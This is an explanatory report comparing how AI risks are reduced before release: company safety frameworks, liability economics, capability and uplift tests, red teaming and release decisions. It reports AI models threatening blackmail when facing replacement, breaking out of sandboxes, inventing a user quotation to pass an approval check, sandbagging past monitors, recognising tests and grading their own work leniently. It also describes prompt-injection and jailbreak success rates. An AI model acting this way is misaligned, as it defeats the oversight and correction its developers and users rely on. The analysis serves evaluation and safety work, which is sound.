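# How AI Risks Are Reduced Before Use: Policies, Institutions and Tests Compared

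## What does it mean to reduce AI risk before use?

Reducing AI risk before use means finding out what harm an AI system could do, and making that harm less likely or less severe, before anyone relies on the system. The developer's own staff count too, since they usually use a model before the public does. Developers test their models and write rules for when to release them. Government institutes also test some models, outside auditors check some of the developers' claims, and a growing body of law requires evidence or, for certain products, permission. These measures apply to two kinds of AI. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, answer medical questions and operate other software. The most capable of them are called frontier models. Other systems do one job, such as reading a scan or ranking job applicants.

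*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a typical case. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way, but the companies added the safeguards because they could not show that the models were safe. Much of the argument about AI risk is over what to do when neither has been shown.

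### Risk, safety and security

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. This number is useful, but it doesn't show whether people could recover from the loss.

Writers use "safety" and "security" in different ways. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. Safety is protection against accidents and unwanted behaviour, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to someone who trusts it. Security is protection against people who deliberately attack the system, steal it or use it to cause harm. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, lets the receiver spot accidental errors. But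 someone who intercepts the message can change it and compute a new checksum to match. Preventing this requires a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but still vulnerable to hackers.

Researchers disagree about whether misuse is a safety or a security problem. Bengio and colleagues count it under safety and use "security" only for technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Lin and colleagues call it a security failure when someone deliberately tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. Dividing risks by intent is more useful for comparing tests, because only an adversary deliberately looks for the one case that the testers missed.

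Safeguards are measures that lower risk, including filters, training a model to refuse certain requests, and limits on who gets access. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail.

### The stages of a system's life

"Before use" sounds like a single moment, but a frontier model passes through several stages, and new people can be harmed at each.

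A developer first trains a model in a long run on large amounts of data, then trains it further to refine what it can do and how it behaves. Training produces a set of learned numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies them has the model. The developer's staff then start using the model internally, often for research or to write the company's own software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside checks on AI companies, points out that harm can arise even if a model never reaches a customer. A check just before public launch comes too late to prevent such harm.

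Some developers then make a limited release to selected users. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, did this in April 2026 with a model called Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems. General release opens the model to the public through a website, through a programming interface, or as weights that anyone can download. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

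After a model is released, developers and customers train it further on new data (fine-tuning), connect it to other software, or give it more computing power while it works on an answer. A chatbot also includes an interface, filters and tools, and a change to any of these can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within weeks or even days.

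### Four parts that every approach needs

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into four tasks: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. For comparing approaches, it is more useful to ask who looks for the risk, what standard sets the level of danger that counts as too much, who decides whether the system goes ahead, and who can compel an unwilling developer to obey. In a restaurant inspection, for example, an inspector checks the kitchen against a hygiene code, and the authority that reads the report decides whether the restaurant can stay open and has the power to close it.

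Most of the approaches to AI supply only some of the parts.

| Approach | Who looks | Whose standard | Who decides | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | Developer or hired testers | None; a test gives a result | Nobody | Nobody |
| Company safety framework | Developer | Developer's | Developer | Nobody outside the company |
| Voluntary testing by a government institute | Institute | None that binds | Developer | Nobody |
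| Outside audit | Auditor | Company's claims, plus law and industry practice | Developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract does |
| Law requiring a published framework | Mostly the developer | Developer's, within limits the law sets | Developer | The state, for the duties in the law |
| Prior approval | Developer and authority | Authority's or legislature's | Authority | Authority |

A safety framework is a company's written rules about which test results require which safeguards. Under prior approval, or licensing, the developer may not release the system until an authority agrees.

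The events around Anthropic's Mythos model show that a government can have access to test AI models without the power to decide whether they are released. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank, Anthropic itself found the danger and restricted the release. The White House then considered a government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies may give the government early access. By then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had testing agreements with five developers. The government could test models that companies chose to share, but the companies still decided whether to release them. Later that month, the government used export controls to block people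 who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Those controls came from a separate body of law, and the government imposed them after Anthropic had already begun giving people access.

Approaches can also borrow parts from one another. Illinois's S.B. 315, for example, requires by law the outside evaluation of frontier models, a check that had been voluntary. A full row in the table does not guarantee a good result. An authority that can refuse a release but has no reliable test to base the refusal on will make mistakes with confidence.

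### Why not simply pay for the harm afterwards?

Most activities are not checked in advance. Nobody inspects a cyclist before each ride, but cyclists have a reason to ride carefully because anyone they injure can sue them. Readers may fairly ask why AI should be treated differently.

The standard treatment of this question is by Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four factors that settle whether society should rely on lawsuits or on safety rules:

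- who knows more about the risk, the private party or the authority
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
- how likely the party is to escape being sued
- what each system costs to run

The middle two are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the danger completely. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. But suppose the firm has only $2 billion in assets. If the disaster happens, the firm goes bankrupt, and the victims or the public bear the other $8 billion. The firm's own expected loss is therefore 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, and it will not spend $50 million to avoid that. A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, gives the same result, because the precaution still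 costs more than the $20 million the firm expects to lose without it.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this in general form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society wants the lowest total of *x + p(x)h*. A firm with assets *y*, and a probability *q* of being sued if it does harm, instead seeks the lowest total of *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. The two agree only when a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Keeping the same 1% risk and $50 million precaution, and changing only the firm:

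| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Expected liability | Does it pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 100% | $20 million | No |
| $5 billion | 100% | $50 million | Indifferent |
| $50 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | 40% | $40 million | No |

The last row matters for AI because a rich firm that expects to escape most lawsuits behaves like a poor one, and it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for AI harms. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the companies that build on it, and the users.

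Developers' knowledge is a reason to favor liability over regulation. A developer generally knows its own model better than an official does, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A regulator has to write one standard for many firms. If the rule requiring the $50 million precaution also bound a firm whose worst accident would cost $1 billion, that firm would spend $50 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. Shavell's model also allows for a regulator that knows something about the risk that the firms do not. A government that tests many companies' models, or has intelligence about would-be attackers, could be in that position.

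Lawsuits also seem cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2005) observes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts cost money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year. This advantage matters less when only a handful of companies build frontier models, and more when thousands of firms sell small AI products.

Shavell also discusses taxing expected harm, which gets around the problem of limited assets without telling anyone how to behave. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but it can pay a $10,000 tax on a 1% chance of causing it. The developer in the AI example could likewise afford a $100 million tax, and would spend $50 million to avoid it. But the authority has to know the probability of harm to set the tax, and nobody has an estimate for the gravest AI risks that would withstand much scrutiny.

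In the original working paper, Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should be constrained directly by rules. In the companion model, it is often best to combine liability with rules. The rules can then be looser than they would be on their own, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier firms to do more than the rules require.

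The argument about ability to pay fits AI companies less well than one might expect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. The leading start-ups are worth far more now, so the argument has weakened for the companies nearest the frontier. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had earlier treated inability to pay as the main problem, was surprised to find other forces stronger, including the race for market share and the fact that a company pays for its safety research while rivals share the benefit.

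The case for early action still holds, but for somewhat different reasons. Some harms are hard to trace, competition rewards haste, and some disasters could be so large that even Alphabet could not pay for them. Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction, in which case no courts would exist to award damages.

### The case for waiting

The most important advantage of acting after an AI system is in use is better information. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI, argues that some harms appear only when a system meets real people and changing data, so no list of risks drawn up in advance can include them. A company can test a chatbot on ten thousand questions and still not learn how talking to it every night for a year affects a lonely person.

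Early rules can also lock in the wrong standard. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between this risk and the danger of waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Their example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which several laws use to decide which models need special care. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, which adds nothing to the training total. A model can therefore stay under the legal threshold and perform as well as one above it. Major legislation takes years to write and the best models improve from month to month, so this will probably happen again.

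Harms can sensibly be sorted by whether anyone can reverse them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a large group of mostly Chinese experts, recommends roughly this approach. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, it prioritizes fast response. For harms that could be widespread and hard to undo, it recommends dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance. But one general-purpose model can cause both kinds of harm, so the same release may need tests for weapons-related capabilities beforehand and a team monitoring for fraud afterwards.

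### Coverage and enforceability

Two measures make it possible to compare approaches as different as a company's promise and a licensing law. Coverage is what an approach reaches. Its questions follow, with examples from CSIS:

- Whom does it bind? California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. California's earlier S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have reached computing providers and auditors too.
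- Which models or products fall under it? US state bills often set a high line for training compute, while the EU's line is lower and officials can also designate smaller models.
- Which risks count? Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons appear in all the US bills. Large-scale manipulation and violations of rights appear only in the EU's rules.
- How bad must the harm be? The current US bills start at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out a great many ordinary injuries.
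- Which stages does it reach, and in particular does it reach internal use and later modification?

Enforceability is how far someone can detect a breach, prove it, punish it and stop it:

- Would anyone outside the company notice that it had broken the rule?
- Could they prove it, using records that they have a right to see?
- Would the penalty cost more than compliance?
- Can anyone halt the release or the internal use, or only impose a fine later?

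If a rule costs $50 million to follow and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching and proving a breach, then by Shavell's arithmetic the fine has to exceed $250 million to make compliance cheaper. Authorities that can withhold permission don't need such a fine to control a public launch, because a company can hardly launch a popular product in secret. But it can secretly use a model internally, so the chance of detection still matters for internal use.

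Few governments are well equipped to reduce AI risk before use. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026, and found that most were stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents.

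## What can tests show before release?

A test puts a model in a situation the tester has chosen and records what happens. Testers then have to infer from the results how the model will behave in situations that users and attackers create later. Developers use four main kinds of test before release. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and uplift trials measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Red teaming measures how well the safeguards withstand attacks. Propensity tests measure what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

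One recent release involved all four. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra filters on biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is the same model with looser filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

### Capability evaluations

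In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results. A score means little without a baseline, which can be human experts, an earlier model, or a mark the developer fixed in advance. Anthropic used all three when it tested Mythos 5.1. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, against a preset mark of 0.80. In a hacking test, it turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for the previous Mythos.

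These numbers don't measure the probability of a disaster. The Firefox test leaves out several of the browser's defences, so its 98% success rate doesn't apply to attacks on a real user's laptop. The virology tasks cover only parts of a much longer process, most of which takes place in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop another biology test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a living cell.

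Anthropic could not rule out that Mythos 5.1 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applied the safeguards for a model that would. Several companies had done the same in 2025. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about hacking. In August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in a coming model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it stated that the model did reach that level (OpenAI, 2026).

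### Elicitation

A model that completes a task in one of these tests has shown that it can do the task, but a model that fails may still be capable of it. The tester may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look safe.

Refusals are the simplest obstacle to measuring what a model can do. A model that refuses a virology question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly, and an attacker who later gets around the refusal can obtain the answer. Anthropic therefore ran many of its weapons-related tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed.

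Test results also depend on how persistently a model tries and what resources it has. A test called ExploitBench divides an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable steps. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps in a single attempt, and 12.61 when the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic first gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Its results improved on every measure when it had a day, two million tokens and graded reports of earlier attempts, and a determined attacker may have even more resources.

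Repeated attempts widen the gap. A model that succeeds 5% of the time looks weak, but someone who can try 20 times and recognize a success has a 64% chance of getting one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Testers are less likely to underestimate a model if they report scores at several budgets and let a second team test it, but neither step establishes the most the model can do. Anthropic concedes that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most scientific help out of its models.

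### Trials with people

An uplift trial compares people who use the model with people who use an older model or only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. A trial is a better test of how much the model helps people than a quiz is, because a person has to understand the model's advice and notice its mistakes.

Participants tried to write a virology protocol with help from Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's test results, reports that their protocols contained 4.3 critical failures on average. Participants had averaged 6.6 with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the still older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Either Opus 4.6 helped less than Opus 4.5, or such trials are too noisy to detect a difference of one failure.

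Ratios are also hard to interpret without the starting rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in a 2025 trial, Opus 4 raised participants' success at planning weapons-related tasks 2.5-fold, just below Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards, which the company applied anyway. A 2.5-fold rise could be from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 75%, and the danger would be very different in each case.

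For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a looser design. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not compare results with and without it. Seven of nine participants believed the task would have been impossible without the model, but such impressions are weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains when they reported working about four times faster with Mythos Preview.

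Anthropic also asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped with catastrophic scenarios. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a zero. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on who they are.

Larger randomized trials would reduce the noise, but testers still could not responsibly let participants carry out their plans, which is the main limit. Uplift trials measure the quality of plans and performance on harmless substitute tasks, so testers have to guess how many good plans would fail in the lab.

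### Red teaming of safeguards

Red teams usually measure how often they get past a model's safeguards, compared with an earlier model or the same model without its filters.

The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. That may be right, but real attackers can also combine two models, so testing one model alone misses some of what attackers can do.

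A red-team result also depends on the skill of the red team. The company Gray Swan builds an automated attacker for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read. The attacker made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. An extra filter lowered the two rates to 2.05% and 12.80%.

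Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker had practised on the very scenarios in the test, which a real attacker could not do. That is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the 9% figure any more reliable, because that attacker had the same advantage. The practical remedy is to keep hiring better attackers, pay outsiders who find holes, and publish how much effort each result took, so that readers can see when a safeguard has withstood only 74 hours of testing.

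### Tests of a model's own tendencies

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record whether it does. In a 2025 test that The Decoder describes, Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84% of runs, it threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible. The test shows that Opus 4 could resort to blackmail under a particular kind of pressure, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

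Tests before release normally compare a new model with an earlier one, and the most useful finding is often the cause of a problem. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every model guessed at credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behavior to training tasks that had accidentally rewarded it. It released Mythos 5.1 with the behavior still present, but removed about half of its computer-use training environments from future training runs, which should help later models.

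Developers sometimes fix a dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. For example, early versions of Opus 4 would give instructions for making explosives and drugs if someone phrased the request cleverly. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to prevent this, and mostly suppressed the behaviour with further training.

The developer's tests miss other behaviours. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, had read files outside the environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing.

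### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a test of *n* trials finds no failures. If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

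| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is only the highest rate that the test did not rule out, so the true rate may be zero. A popular chatbot can reach 10 million uses quickly.

In tests with Gray Swan's stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 happened after a filter had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted no successes among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.11%, or up to about 10,600 failures in 10 million uses. Even this bound is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

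The 2,826 requests came from 40 scenarios. If a scenario that resists one attack tends to resist the others too, the test provides far less information than 2,826 independent trials would. In the extreme case, where every attack on a scenario has the same result, the test is equivalent to 40 trials, and the bound rises to about 7%. Another of Gray Swan's tests shows the same kind of dependence. Single attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in a set of 15 would succeed in 8.6% of cases, but the measured figure was 6.5%, as one would expect if some scenarios are much weaker than others.

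The 2,826 requests were not a random sample either, because the filter had already diverted those that looked most like hacking. Tests usually differ from real use even more than this, because people write in untested languages, talk to a chatbot for months, and connect it to new software. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against an attacker, who can find one request that works and repeat it. Developers therefore need red teams as well as random samples.

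Automation makes it practical to run more trials. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts for this model, which could reach the third row of the table if the trials were independent. But some behaviour is even rarer. When Anthropic's staff used Fable 5.1 before its release, monitoring software detected it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, the model invented a quotation from a user to pass a check that required the user's approval. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would miss behaviour this rare at least nine times in ten. Monitoring internal use can find it, but only after the company has started using the model.

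### When a model recognizes the test

These calculations assume that the object being tested behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption is less safe for language models than for dice or brake pads.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how Anthropic tested its next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The figures alone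 therefore cannot establish how much of the drop is due to better behaviour and how much to better recognition of tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a search inside six models for signs that they recognize tests. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe correctly picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model when it read that model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the probe could be detecting the style of test prompts rather than anything like a belief about being in a test.

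Models that recognize a test may not change their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) as reporting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were in a test. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned tests far more often than its predecessors.

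*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models recognize when they are being tested, warns that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So the blackmail result from 2025 might overstate the danger, and the sandbox result from 2026 might understate it.

One proposed remedy is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The method worked on a model built for the purpose, and it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. More realistic tests also help, at least until models learn to recognize those. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment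 assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, which left the developer with one less piece of evidence.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability test might score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine the tests developers use to choose safeguards, because a low score would lead them to choose weaker ones.

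Models can sandbag when told to, meaning they deliberately perform worse than they could. According to MindStudio, an AI software vendor, OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to give worse answers than it could and to hide that it was doing so. The monitoring systems meant to catch this rarely did. The experiment does not show that models are inclined to sandbag without being told to, and there is little evidence so far that released models are. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the internal use of Fable 5.1, and few signs of it when it studied the model's internals.

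How reassuring this is depends on how well the monitors work. In a different experiment, Mythos 5.1 had to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 22% of attempts when it did not reason in writing first and in 13.9% when it did.

One way to catch a model that deliberately underperforms comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, which defeats a check for below-chance scores. A more capable model could presumably also aim for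 a believable mediocre score.

Other methods are meant to recover the hidden ability. In 2024 Tice and colleagues did this by adding random noise to a model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses a contest to test how far such methods can be trusted. One team trains five models. Some underperform under certain conditions, and others are decoys with harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team has to work out which models are underperforming, and on which tests. The decoys are included because a detector that flags every odd model is of little use. Even a detector that succeeds in this contest has only been shown to work on models that people trained to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might look different.

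### Worn-out tests, leaked answers and short deadlines

Evaluators can learn little about the next model from even a good test once successive models all score above its threshold and stronger models no longer score higher. Researchers call such a test saturated. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks in April, while the generally stronger Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 in September. Anthropic has retired a hacking benchmark because it was saturated, and it no longer runs its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them.

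Developers then rely on judgement. Anthropic's main reason for thinking that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers is that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close. Writing about the next release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that the scores rise each time, Anthropic decides that they are not yet high enough, and nobody outside the company knows what score would be. The complaint seems right, and the best answer is to state the score beforehand. Anthropic did this for a test in which the model diagnoses past faults in the company's own software. It expects any model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. A harder test with a stated pass mark is useful until models pass it too, which lately has taken months.

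Leaked questions produce the opposite error, a score that is too high. Published questions and answers end up on the internet, where models can learn them during training. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, avoided this by giving Anthropic unpublished gene sequences. A model can't memorize answers that are kept secret, but it can still practise on similar tasks. METR thought that Mythos 5.1 might have done so before its most impressive result, on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model.

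Grading can also go wrong. In one hacking benchmark, separate software checked whether each attack worked, and the model being tested then judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended flaw. Anthropic found elsewhere that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The obvious remedy is to use outside graders. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's models, though only on models that were already public.

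Outside testers have little time before release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tests of its own. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded from this that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Using the company's own data lets a small team assess much more in ten days, but any errors in that data carry over into the team's assessment.

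### Changes after testing

Starting earlier would give testers more time, but they would be testing a version that nobody will use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared an early internal version of Mythos Preview with the one Anthropic's partners received in April and found the later one much stronger at hacking. By contrast, METR's early version of Mythos 5.2 was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released, as thezvi notes.

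Anthropic is not entirely clear in its report about which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. It first says that all its tests for catastrophic risks used the final version, but a few pages later it says that the expert red teaming, the trials with people and some of the automated biology tests used an earlier version without refusal training. Anthropic considers the two versions similar enough for its conclusions to hold, but acknowledges that the difference lowers its confidence somewhat.

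Filters also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how they affected outside tests of the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a filter sent suspicious prompts to Opus 4.8 instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Testers who did not search that log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure.

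Whether a tester should include Fable's filters and substitute model depends on the threat. Tests that include them show what a member of the public can do with Fable, while tests of the bare model show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Developers can address late changes to a model by testing it again. This works well for automated tests, which they can rerun on the final version at modest cost. A 16-hour exercise with biologists is much harder to repeat for every version, so the tests that most closely resemble real misuse are also the most likely to have been run on an older version.

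## How do companies decide whether to release a model?

People at the company decide whether to release a model, and at most leading developers they follow the company's own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. In most of these frameworks, the company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put certain protections in place before going further.

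### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much of the reasoning behind it.

The company starts with a severe harm, in this case a cyberattack on systems that many people depend on. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely. OpenAI uses two levels, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for models that create an unprecedented one. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

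Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered two more flaws and used them in an attack. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

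The level determines which safeguards the company needs. For a High model, OpenAI requires them before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI had to cover two dangers:

- People might use Astra for attacks. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
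- Astra might attack something on its own. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps, which gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

The second result needs some caution because a model that recognized the trap would also have avoided it, and thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already good at recognizing tests.

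Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on September 3 after planning to limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI also has to record why it accepted the remaining risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to satisfy California and EU law, it promises to include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold.

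The standard for the decision is the vaguest part of this process. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. Filters and monitors add protection, so the final failure rate should be lower, but OpenAI alone judges whether it is low enough.

### What companies have promised since 2023

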